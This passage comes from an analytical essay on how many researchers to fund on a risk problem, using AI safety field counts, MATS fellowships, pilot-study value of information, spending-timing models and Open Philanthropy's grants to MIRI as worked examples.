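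The number of postdocs, who do much of the hands-on work in a laboratory, grew rapidly, while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. Much of the increase came from postdocs born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. Attracting people from abroad can raise a country's supply limit, but not the world's.

Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling increased scientific output. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate. Another study compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one, and found that the grant had only a small effect on how much they published. But nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and counts of papers would not reveal an improvement in their quality. Most of the scientific community thought that the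 doubling significantly increased the growth of knowledge. But according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, it produced no dramatic outpouring of good research and made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

A research grant can also increase the future supply of suitable people, because doing research trains the researcher. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that a funder choosing between two equally good proposals should prefer the younger scientist, who has more years left in which to use the training. This argument is weaker if the catastrophe could happen within a decade, since an older scientist may then have as many useful years left.

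### Unequal ability and the hundredth hire

In most fields a few people do a large share of the work, so the value of the next hire depends on who it is. The running example has so far left this out by treating every researcher-year as equally productive.

The best-known description of this inequality is Price's law, which holds that half of a field's work comes from a number of people equal to the square root of the field's size. In a field of 400 people, 20 would produce half the work. The law fits the evidence poorly. When Nicholls tested it on 50 data sets in 1988, that number of the most prolific authors wrote considerably less than half of the papers. Some of the earlier studies that Nicholls reviewed suggested that about 15% of authors write half of the papers, which would be 60 people in a field of 400.

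Lotka's law, which says that the number of authors with x publications is proportional to 1/x<sup>α</sup>, fits better. Nicholls found that an α of about 2.5 fitted the sciences and humanities well. At that value, three quarters of authors publish only one paper. Fewer than 2% publish ten or more, but they write about a quarter of all papers. About 14% of authors write half of the papers, close to the 15% in the earlier studies.

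Neither law determines how a field's output changes as it grows. Someone who counted AI safety researchers in 2022 at first took Price's law to mean that output grows only linearly while the number of researchers grows exponentially. After a reader pointed out that the square root of an exponential is still an exponential, the same person fitted Lotka's law to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, with an α of 2.3. In this calculation, doubling the number of authors doubled the number of posts, because it assumed that new authors would have the same mix of ability as existing ones.

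If the funder can't judge ability in advance, the hundredth hire has the same expected value as the first, as in the earlier example where one unknown recruit out of 100 would solve the problem.

At the other extreme, the funder ranks everybody perfectly and hires the best first. With an α of 2.5, the number of people who produce at least x is roughly proportional to x<sup>−1.5</sup>. The person ranked r therefore produces about r<sup>−2/3</sup> times as much as the best person. The hundredth person produces a little less than a twentieth as much as the best, and about 40% of the average for the top hundred.

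A second hundred people would then raise total output by only 31%. On the logarithmic curve, growing from 100 people to 200 would add about 4 percentage points to the chance of success instead of the usual 10. This reduction is in addition to the diminishing returns from running out of easy problems.

Real funders are somewhere in between. The number of papers a person writes also depends on seniority, co-authors and luck, so the distribution doesn't reflect talent alone. Writing many papers is also different from solving the problem. An employer with a good record of picking people should expect its hundredth hire to be much weaker than its first.

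### Whether newcomers hold back the best researchers

A new hire could reduce total progress by taking up the time of better researchers. Suppose a newcomer does half of a normal researcher's work in the first year and takes up a fifth of the time of a senior researcher, who does three times a normal researcher's work. The field gains 0.5 researcher-years and loses 0.6, so it is slightly worse off if the newcomer leaves after that year. If the newcomer stays and does a normal researcher's work for four more years without supervision, the field gains a net 3.9 researcher-years over the five years.

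People in AI safety have disagreed strongly about whether growing the field helps. In 2022, when about 150 people worked full time on technical AI safety, one essay argued that the field probably needed tens of thousands of people for several decades. Its author was not surprised that 150 people had made little progress, because usually only one in thousands of scientists makes a significant breakthrough, even over decades of work. More people would also produce more research agendas, making it more likely that one was right.

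A critic replied that a company with a hard technical problem assigns its best people to it and supports them well, and almost never assigns 10,000 people. The critic thought that many of the people most likely to make progress on alignment were busy dealing with newcomers instead. In interviews, top researchers often complained that their research environment had got worse as people with less context joined the field.

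The critic also thought that large groups tend towards conformity. The number of research groups was growing, but nearly all of their agendas seemed to be at least five years old. Startups can at least measure their success in money, but alignment researchers have no measure that simple, so the critic feared that 10,000 of them would compete over something that had little to do with progress, as psychologists had done with statistical significance.

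The essay offers other explanations for the lack of new agendas. Newcomers may have deferred too much to established researchers, and it is easier to join an existing agenda than to invent one. The essay also describes the 10,000 people as spread across hundreds of separate organisations, so each person would deal with no more colleagues than before. But it accepts that the field couldn't yet make good use of that many people.

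The critic's account is a good reason to protect the time of the best researchers, but only weak evidence that 150 people were enough. It relied on interviews, and not everyone interviewed had the same complaint. Chu and Evans found their signs of crowding in fields that published many thousands of papers a year. The harm to senior researchers also depends on who supervises the newcomers, and a funder can influence that, for example by paying competent, moderately experienced researchers to do it.

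A member of MIRI's staff described a different shortage, of people who could come up with promising new ideas. MIRI most wanted to hire such people but had found them to be rare. The staff member wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches to alignment, so that much of the field could later move to whichever worked best. A funder may be able to find a thousand people who could extend an existing approach but only ten who could start a new one, so it needs to estimate the supply of people for each kind of work separately.

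### How many people AI safety has

According to the most detailed public count, the AI safety field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, in September 2025. The same person had counted about 300 and 100 in 2022.

The count covers people at organisations that work on AI safety, so it leaves out many who do the same research elsewhere. An academic in technical AI safety thought this made it a significant underestimate and suggested looking at places such as Chinese research institutes. Several of the non-technical figures may be too high. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, but one of the centre's staff guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to governing the most transformative kinds of AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research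 twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

Such counts can depend heavily on definitions. When a reader checked the non-technical organisations in the 2022 count, the total fell from 93 to about 55, mainly because several of them did little research on AI safety.

A total for the whole field is also a poor guide to the supply of people for any one topic. In the 2025 list, the active organisations in agent foundations, which includes MIRI's earlier research, had only eight people in total. A funder interested in HRAD would learn more from counting those eight, and the logicians who might join them, than from counting the other 600.

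Applications help us estimate how many more people could join. MATS is a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors for its first full-scale programme, and *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in 2022. By the summer of 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or roughly 7% of those who completed every stage of the application.

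The number of capable people who want to enter AI safety has probably grown faster than the number of places. Somebody from MATS reported that fellows' technical ability had consistently risen, as measured by mentors' ratings, coding tests and the jobs they later got. If the programme had been running out of suitable people, its growth should have lowered these measures. A low acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that the field is turning away good researchers, because most rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

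Employers seem to be short of people who can supervise. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior researchers was limiting how many people organisations could take on. Because they had so little time for supervision, organisations hired extremely selectively, which kept promising candidates out of the field.

Surprisingly, then, MATS accepted only 27% of the people who applied to be mentors in its winter 2026 programme, down from 100% in summer 2022. Most applicants may not have been good enough, or MATS may have lacked the money or space for more. Mentoring a fellow for a few months is also a much smaller commitment than managing a permanent employee, so the field may have plenty of people willing to mentor but too few who can run a research team. This resembles what happened to the NIH's postdocs and principal investigators.

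Training, at least, seems able to expand. MATS is moving to three fellowships a year. If each took 120 people, MATS alone would train 360 a year, more than half the size of the entire technical field in the 2025 count. It offers fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that roughly 80% of recent fellows who applied to continue after the main programme were accepted, so the strictest selection happens at entry.

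MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but some of them would have entered the field anyway, and others may have taken jobs that equally good candidates would have filled. A funder could find out how much a programme like this raises the supply limit by comparing its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, as economists did with applicants for NIH grants.

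In AI safety, "as many as are available" could mean the number of people existing teams can supervise this year, or the much larger number of capable applicants, many of whom would first need managers. A funder who wants to support the larger group should probably spend more on experienced supervisors and new organisations than on raising salaries for junior researchers.

### Whether AI systems loosen the limit

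AI systems might also raise the supply limit by doing some of the research. If they made every researcher twice as productive, six logicians would achieve as much as twelve, which would reduce the risk by another 2 basis points. But on a logarithmic curve, the next researcher-year would still add 4.8 millionths, because each new person would do twice as much work and each unit of work would reduce the risk half as much, so the funder should still hire the same number of people. If AI systems could contribute the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years without supervision, the next human researcher-year would add less than 0.3 millionths, and anyone with a good alternative should take it.

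AI systems might be able to do a project's engineering long before they can choose its approach or judge its results. Some applicants who are suitable today would then no longer be useful, and senior researchers would have even more work to check. After its interviews, MATS concluded that automation was already raising the standard for human researchers and making the shortage of supervisors worse.

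## When to add people, and starting small to learn

In the running example, 290 researcher-years could mean 29 people working for ten years, or a team that starts with 6 people and grows by about a third every year. The growing team would reach 76 people in the tenth year and do most of its work in the last three years. If the catastrophe would come after ten years, both plans reduce the risk by 9.7 basis points. If it would come after five, the steady team would have put in 145 researcher-years and reduced the risk by 7.7 basis points, while the growing team would have put in only 57 and reduced it by 5.0. But the growing team would do most of its work later, when people knew more about the problem.

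### What to do early and what to leave

Toby Ord argued in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project that the timing of work can greatly change its value. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to reduce it. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that another risk mattered more, that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Better tools might also make the work much easier later. Ord thought these effects could plausibly make specific research worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth if done later.

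Other kinds of work are more valuable early. Changing a field's direction does more good before the field has trained hundreds of specialists in the wrong subject. Training and better management help for longer if they come sooner. Recruitment can compound because recruits recruit others, and Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and more into research on specific risks in later decades.

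He was least certain about research that has to happen in sequence. Such research is a reason to start early, however many people are available. The business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord did allow for some early specialist research. It can show whether a risk is credible and which parts deserve attention, and it can give the subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers. A reader added that doing interesting research is a better way to attract researchers than only talking about it, which attracts people who like talking. So a small research team can be worth funding early even if its results contribute little to the final solution.

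When Ord wrote the article, the median expert in a survey had put an even chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040. He took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. More than ten years have passed since then, so even by his schedule the balance should have shifted towards direct research.

### Preparing for an early catastrophe

If a catastrophe comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on it, so each person's work matters more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that people should therefore prepare for early scenarios more than their probability alone would justify. If returns to research are logarithmic, the next researcher-year adds ten times as much after 100 researcher-years as after 1,000. A scenario that leaves time for only 100 then deserves as much of the next researcher's attention as one that is ten times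 as likely but leaves time for 1,000.

He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years ahead, and asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate four ratios. For the three that his first model uses, the median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come in the early period as in the later one, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying them gives the value of extra work on the early case relative to the later one:

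0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

This leaves out the effect of present work on how much work others do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that effort grows exponentially and that adding 1% to the total now keeps every later total 1% higher. In the running example, a 1% increase is worth about 0.03 basis points whether it raises the total from 100 to 101 or from 1,000 to 1,010, so the later case loses no value through diminishing returns. The comparison depends instead on how much work each case has already received, and the median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

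He expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded only weakly that people should do more about early scenarios. The individual estimates varied widely, and those for the total work that the later case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much as the early case. The figure of 3.3 also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. With square-root returns, ten times as much work would reduce the value of the next researcher-year only by a factor of about 3.2, and the two cases would be almost equally worthwhile.

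Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2015. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else changed, the ratio in favour of the early case would be 15 to 1 under the first model and 3 to 1 under the second. I think this makes Cotton-Barratt's conclusion considerably stronger for AI, though not necessarily for other risks.

There may also be a bias against such work. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an early scenario with a 1% chance will very probably look foolish afterwards, even if the decision was good. But a field can also put too much into such work. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at an early arrival of AI is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio. If there is a one in five chance that the catastrophe comes within five years, a project that needs five years to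 produce results still keeps 80% of its value.

### A model of how fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate how quickly funders should spend on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

The model has a single funder with $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest grows, by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Influence has a half-life of a little under three years. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of the research and influence the funder has when AGI arrives. The user enters a probability for each arrival date, and the model searches for the spending schedule with the best overall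 chance of success.

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% of their capital each year, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. If AGI was likely by 2030, the best rate for the rest of the decade averaged about 35% if making it safe was hard, and about 25% if that was easier. If AGI was likely only by 2050, the best rate was about 5% for a hard problem and about 15% for an easy one. The S-shaped curve probably explains why difficulty raised the best rate in the first case and lowered it in the second. A funder with little time can reach the steep part of the curve only by spending heavily at once, whereas one with decades can save until it has enough money to get there.

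They estimated that the best schedule was usually 5 to 15% better than spending only investment returns. Compared with a projection of what funders were doing, the claimed gain was 15 to 50% in one version of the article and 5 to 35% in another. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 22%.

The economist Phil Trammell thought the approach was largely on the right track for a funder who controlled all the money. But a funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will respond, which turns the problem into a game that is much harder to solve. He also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One mistake made the results for spending after a "fire alarm" (a warning that AGI is about to arrive) depend on the unit of money. The main results assumed no such spending, so that mistake should not affect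 them. Cook later called this part of the model "subtly problematic" and said he hadn't recalculated it.

Another commenter thought spending so much more would be a terrible idea, and suspected that the model ignored the harm from a reputation for wastefulness. The model also assumes there is always something else worth funding, but funders might already be supporting every project they thought did more good than harm. It counts only the chance that AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value in it. Someone who built a similar model found that allowing for other uses of the money greatly reduced the recommended spending, though it was still better to spend faster if AGI would arrive earlier.

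I trust that last conclusion much more than any of the percentages. Even the starting capital was very uncertain. Cook and Corlouer derived their $4 billion from a total of $32 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

Cook has acknowledged that the model leaves out labour, which is its most serious gap for somebody choosing a headcount. Unspent money can earn interest until it is needed, but a researcher who isn't hired this year will start a different career, so a funder who saves for ten years may find nobody to hire.

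### What finding out is worth

Dewey's rule was to support enough HRAD research that, if it mattered more than it seemed to, people would be reasonably likely to find out. A funder can quantify this by calculating the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a larger commitment.

In the running example, suppose a pilot would change the funder's credence from 10% to either 40% or zero. The funder's present credence should equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by their probabilities, so the pilot must have a one-in-four chance of raising it to 40%. A funder who expects the pilot to raise its credence on average should raise it now instead of paying for the pilot.

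The table gives the best size for each credence, assuming as before that the researchers could reduce the risk by 1 millionth per researcher-year elsewhere.

| Credence | Best size in researcher-years | Expected benefit (millionths) | Benefit minus opportunity cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 290 | 975 | 685 |
| 40% | 1,158 | 5,503 | 4,345 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A funder who commits to 290 researcher-years at once therefore gains 685 millionths, or about 6.8 basis points. Running a pilot first gives a one-in-four chance of gaining 4,345 millionths, for an expected gain of 1,086. If the pilot takes 30 researcher-years, subtracting what that time would have achieved elsewhere leaves 1,056 millionths, or about 10.6 basis points, which is over 50% more than the gain from committing at once.

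This calculation generously assumes that the pilot settles the question completely and causes no delay, and that the funder can find enough people for the larger programme. It also assumes, slightly ungenerously, that the pilot does none of the work needed to finish the research.

About half of the pilot's gain here comes from closing the programme after a bad result, and the rest comes from expanding it after a good one. The net benefit would be 8.7 basis points if the funder closed the programme after a bad result but kept to 290 researcher-years after a good one, and 8.4 if it expanded after a good result but carried on to 290 after a bad one. Dewey wrote only about discovering that HRAD was more important than it appeared, but discovering that it was less important would be about as useful.

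The pilot could be much larger and still be worthwhile. Learning the answer immediately, without using any researcher time, would add about 400 millionths to the net benefit, so a funder should be willing to use up to about 400 researcher-years to learn it. That is more than the whole programme would have used without a pilot. Starting small may therefore be the wrong choice if only a larger pilot would settle the question.

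But information has no value if it wouldn't change what the funder does. For the six logicians whose alternative was an ordinary job, discovering that the theory was useless would free 60 researcher-years worth a total of 0.06 millionths elsewhere. If nobody else could join them after a good result, a pilot would achieve almost nothing, and all six should start at once.

### Weak results and late ones

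Real pilots are rarely conclusive. The next table still assumes a pilot of 30 researcher-years, but now the pilot's result is sometimes wrong. After each result, the funder updates its credence and chooses the best size of effort for that credence.

| How often the pilot is right | Credence after a good result | Credence after a bad result | Net benefit (basis points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 40% | 0% | 10.6 |
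| 80% of the time | 23% | 3% | 7.8 |
| 70% | 17.5% | 5% | 7.1 |
| 60% | 13% | 7% | 6.7 |
| No pilot | 10% | 10% | 6.8 |

A pilot that is right 80% of the time loses about three quarters of the gain. If it is right only 60% of the time, the funder would do slightly better to skip it. The funder would still learn something from the results, but the best size would change too little to justify the pilot's 30 researcher-years.

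Delay can have the same effect. Suppose the catastrophe would come in ten years and the funder could never employ more than 50 people at a time. A conclusive two-year pilot would leave time for another 400 researcher-years, and the net benefit would be 9.4 basis points. With a five-year pilot, the net benefit would be 8.4. An eight-year pilot would leave time for only 100 researcher-years, and the net benefit would be 6.1, which is worse than committing at the start without knowing whether the research was any good.

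### Deciding in advance what would count

A pilot needs a target result named in advance, a date for judging it, and a rule for what happens next. Without these, the team can nearly always point to some progress, and the funder can nearly always find a reason to continue at the same size. Steady progress is a poor test because a programme of almost any size can achieve it, as the comparison of different sizes showed.

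The result should be much more likely if the research matters than if it doesn't. In the 80% row of the table, a good result is four times as likely in the promising case as in the other case, so it raises the odds of the promising case from 1:3 to 4:3. A published paper would rarely be such a result, since competent researchers can publish on a useless theory almost as easily as on a useful one.

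HRAD shows how hard it can be to find a good test. One commenter on Dewey's write-up complained that the research had no way to get feedback from experiments, and promised to pay more attention once a theory paper described an experiment that could prove it wrong. Dewey agreed that such feedback is hard to get for some problems, but thought people could get more of it by trying to use HRAD to diagnose problems in existing AI systems.

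In a pilot, a few researchers might spend two years using a theory of logical uncertainty to predict the kinds of position in which a Go program would wrongly estimate its chance of winning. Other researchers would make predictions using ordinary methods, and someone outside both groups would test the program. If the first group correctly predicted important failures that the second missed, the funder would expand the effort to a size agreed beforehand.

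It is less clear what the funder should do if the theory failed. Much of Dewey's credence that HRAD would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI won't resemble today's systems, which a test on a Go program can't examine. Suppose 6 of the 10 percentage points come from that possibility. A conclusive test of the rest might then have a one-in-four chance of raising the credence to 22%, and otherwise lower it to 6%. At 6% the best size is still about 174 researcher-years, so a bad result would justify shrinking the programme but not closing it. The net benefit with this pilot would be 7.1 basis points, only slightly more than without one, so following Dewey's rule may help a funder very little in the case of HRAD.

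Dewey also hoped to see whether other AI researchers became advocates. He said he didn't know how many it would take to change his mind, because that would depend largely on who they were and why they were interested. That is reasonable for a personal belief, but a pilot needs a more definite test. For example, the funder could check whether, within three years, at least two of the researchers who reviewed HRAD unfavourably had chosen to use its results in their own work.

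Failures in earlier AI systems could also provide evidence about HRAD. Dewey expected that if the lack of a basic theory left AI exposed to many unforeseen problems, some would probably show up in earlier systems, though he acknowledged that others might appear only in very capable ones. A funder could wait for such failures without paying for a large HRAD team, but would still need a few people who understood the theory well enough to recognise a failure it could have prevented. This seems to me the best argument for keeping a small team when no decisive test is available.

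### Pilots that are too small

A pilot can fail because it was too small to succeed. In the running example, even the easiest case takes 10 researcher-years, so a funder who gave the team 8 and then asked whether it had solved anything would learn nothing.

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson expect the value of research to follow an S-shaped curve for a related reason. Early in a field, the problems are vague and tangled, and researchers have to work out the main questions before they can answer them. Progress is slow at first, then speeds up as each good answer suggests several new questions. They don't test this model on the history of any field, but it fits the common experience of starting on an unfamiliar problem. For a new field, a clear list of questions might be a more sensible goal for the pilot than an answer to one of them.

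Suppose a small pilot never gives a good result when the research is useless, and gives one only half the time when the research is promising. If the pilot gives no good result, the funder's credence that the research is promising should fall from 10% to 5.7%, which still justifies about 165 researcher-years. A funder who adjusts the programme this way gets a net benefit of 7.7 basis points, compared with 6.8 without a pilot. A funder who treats the lack of a good result as proof of failure and closes the programme gets only 5.1. Before starting a pilot, the funder should therefore estimate how likely it is to give a good result if the research is promising.

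### Growing quickly and closing down

After a successful pilot, the best size in the example rises to 1,158 researcher-years, or about 145 people for eight years. Even if a pilot team of six doubled every year, it would take more than four and a half years to reach that size. While it grew, about half its members would be in their first year, when the senior researcher's time they take up may be worth more than their own work, as in the earlier example. Ord also warned that rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

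A funder that hopes to expand should therefore use the pilot to train supervisors, particularly since experienced ones are already scarce in AI safety. Six people who have each learned to supervise two others are a much better basis for a large programme than six who have worked alone, and training them would be worth slightly slower results.

Closing a team also wastes researchers' time. If each person loses half a year finding other work, a team of 29 loses about 15 researcher-years and a team of six loses three, both small compared with the 290 researcher-years at stake. The bigger danger is that the funder won't close the team, because it knows the people involved and they can always suggest one more promising thing to try. Somebody with no stake in the programme should judge the result, and the funder should agree at the start to pay for a few months of job-hunting. Fixed-term contracts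 make closure easier but may put off the people with the best alternatives, whose work would have made the pilot most informative.

Whether the funder needs to start with a small team depends on whether a larger one would produce the evidence sooner. A team of 29 does about 30 researcher-years of work in its first year. If that work would settle the question, the funder could hire all 29, review the programme after a year, and have a larger team ready to grow if the result was good. But some evidence takes time however many people work on it, for instance if it depends on other researchers reading and using the results. If it takes five years, it makes sense to start with six people, because they would use 30 researcher-years before the funder finds out, while a team of 29 would use 145.

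## Two efforts whose size was set, and what followed

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI and the American search for near-Earth asteroids both began small and grew. The people in charge of each effort explained how they had chosen its size, but they had very different evidence to work with.

### The first grant to MIRI

In 2016 MIRI had seven technical researchers and seven research contractors, and it expected to spend about $1.75 million, up from $950,000 in 2014. It planned to grow to 13–17 technical researchers and a budget of $3–4 million, then stop focusing on growth. Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI would put any money beyond that level into prizes for open questions in AI safety.

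Open Philanthropy considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It recommended $500,000 instead, mainly because of the review of five HRAD results. For that review, it had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, so that it could better judge what another new researcher might contribute. This was sensible, because a review of MIRI's most famous papers would not have shown that.

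The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy's overall impression was that the five results matched what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A donor to MIRI called this comparison unfair because MIRI was also working out how to state new problems, which is slower than filling in the details of an established field.

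MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were only weak evidence. Open Philanthropy saw no better way to assess progress, other than the long conversations it was already having with MIRI's staff and other researchers.

The advisors also strongly agreed that HRAD was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

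Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for a grant to MIRI of "any figure between $0 and $1.5 million per year". It chose $500,000 because that seemed to signal its attitude to MIRI most accurately, and because it expected to give similar amounts to strong academic researchers. Both reasons are reasonable, but neither depends on what a fifth or tenth researcher would achieve.

The donor who objected to the review came closer to the economist's rule. By late 2016, other technical work on AI safety was growing quickly and seemed to need people more than money, while MIRI had just missed a fundraising target. The donor guessed that this made MIRI look 5 to 20 times better as a place to send money than as a place to send researchers, but was very unsure of the figure.

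### Why the grant grew in 2017

In October 2017, a few months after Dewey wrote that he was ambivalent about expansion, Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. The annual amount was two and a half times the earlier one and not far below the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had turned down. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

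Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. After the review, it still wasn't convinced that the research was valuable, and most of its advisors' arguments still suggested otherwise. But it became more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

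The other reason, which was unrelated to the research, was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. On the logarithmic curve, a programme 2.5 times as large is justified only by a credence 2.5 times as high. Open Philanthropy didn't claim that one review had raised its credence that much, and some of the increase reversed a reduction it had made for appearances.

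One sceptic had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The sceptic lost, and the money went to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.65 million in 2019. It saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and set the amount by combining committee members' judgements. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) describes the same procedure for a grant of $7.7 million. The four grants total about $14.6 million. The published reasons for the last two, which make up most of that sum, don't show what the committee members thought more money would achieve.

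### What MIRI did with the money

The grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend them on any of its work. In 2017 it moved its main effort from HRAD to new research directions that involved much more engineering. At the end of that year it announced that it wanted to add about ten research staff within two years. Two years later it had added eight, and a ninth was about to join, which would bring the research team to 20.

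The table shows how MIRI's spending and its main activity changed.

| Year | Spending | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $0.95 million | HRAD |
| 2016 | About $1.75 million | HRAD, with some work on machine learning |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | The directions begun in 2017 |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for a better strategy |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | Communication and policy |
| 2026 (projected) | About $8 million | Communication and policy |

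Most of the budget growth went to other research, and MIRI kept most of its work private by default, so the larger budget doesn't show what happens when HRAD itself gets four times as much money.

In December 2019 MIRI felt that it was making "steady progress" on the new directions, though the concrete results had disappointed it. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that he and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He couldn't tell whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The new directions were a separate programme from HRAD, so this was not a verdict on HRAD. In the same update, MIRI presented new public work much closer to HRAD, including a framework for reasoning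 when none of the hypotheses under consideration is true.

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Over the next two years, the Agent Foundations team, which continued the HRAD work, stayed the same size, and according to MIRI's early 2024 strategy update, nobody tried to expand it. By then MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities, because it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. One staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI's longer-run advantage was in research.

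The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered redirecting the team or sponsoring it as an independent group before deciding to part ways. Later that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that its own alignment research and the wider field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

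### Who still does this work

Abram Demski, one of the researchers who left, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the decision about the team, and later on applying for grants and jobs. He had set up a page where readers could pay for his work directly.

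The work has continued on a small scale. A public list of technical safety research in 2025 includes ten papers on agent foundations, with Demski among the people involved. It also lists three people on a related programme led by Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate who wrote one of the five results in the 2016 review. That programme's funders include two British government bodies and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

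MIRI has plenty of money. It had about seven full-time employees working on communication and a second team working on governance, and it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million in its first fundraiser in six years, followed by $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together these gifts roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI's earlier HRAD team ended because the leaders preferred other work, not because MIRI ran out of money.

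### What the HRAD case says about the three rules

HRAD hasn't produced a theory that developers use to make advanced AI safe. Somebody who gave a mature theory a 10% chance of helping should have expected this, whatever the size of the effort. Suppose that MIRI put 80 researcher-years into HRAD and that the logarithmic curve from the running example applies. The chance of a mature theory was then 30%, and the chance of one that helped was 3%. With 160 researcher-years, the chance of one that helped would have been 4%. The actual result was therefore 97% likely with 80 researcher-years and would have been 96% likely with 160, so it is almost no evidence about which size was better.

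It is little better as evidence about the credence. An optimist who gave HRAD a 60% chance of helping if it matured would still have put the probability of failure at 82%. The rise of deep learning is stronger evidence, because the most capable AI systems of 2026 are built with it, and Dewey and the advisors thought HRAD was least likely to help with such systems. But this evidence came from the rest of the AI industry and would have been available even if MIRI had employed nobody.

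The review of logical induction is a small success for Dewey's rule of paying to keep learning, because a new result reached a suitable expert and then changed a funder's decision. Outsiders learned much less from the growth after 2017, since they can't judge or take up research they can't read. When MIRI gave up the team, it cited a lack of time, and nobody had found out whether a complete theory would have been useful.

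The commenter's rule was never properly tested. MIRI found eight new researchers in two years for its other work, so a shortage of people was probably not the main limit on HRAD in 2017. Demski's search for funding in 2024 is a clearer case for the rule. He was an experienced specialist who wanted to continue, and his best alternative may have done little to reduce existential risk. Unless somebody had a better use for his time, even a low credence in the work could have justified paying him.

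MIRI's leaders came closest to following the economist's rule when they moved to policy, because they compared what research and communication could each achieve in the time left, but they published no estimate of either. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked which past projects had succeeded, which failures had been justified, and how MIRI had divided its budget among them. An employee replied, as a personal opinion, that the Agent Foundations team had been a "slam dunk at the time", and that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet although it led to essentially nothing. The employee also said that MIRI decides whether a project is worth doing and then looks for the resources, which does not determine how large the project should be.

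### Counting the asteroids

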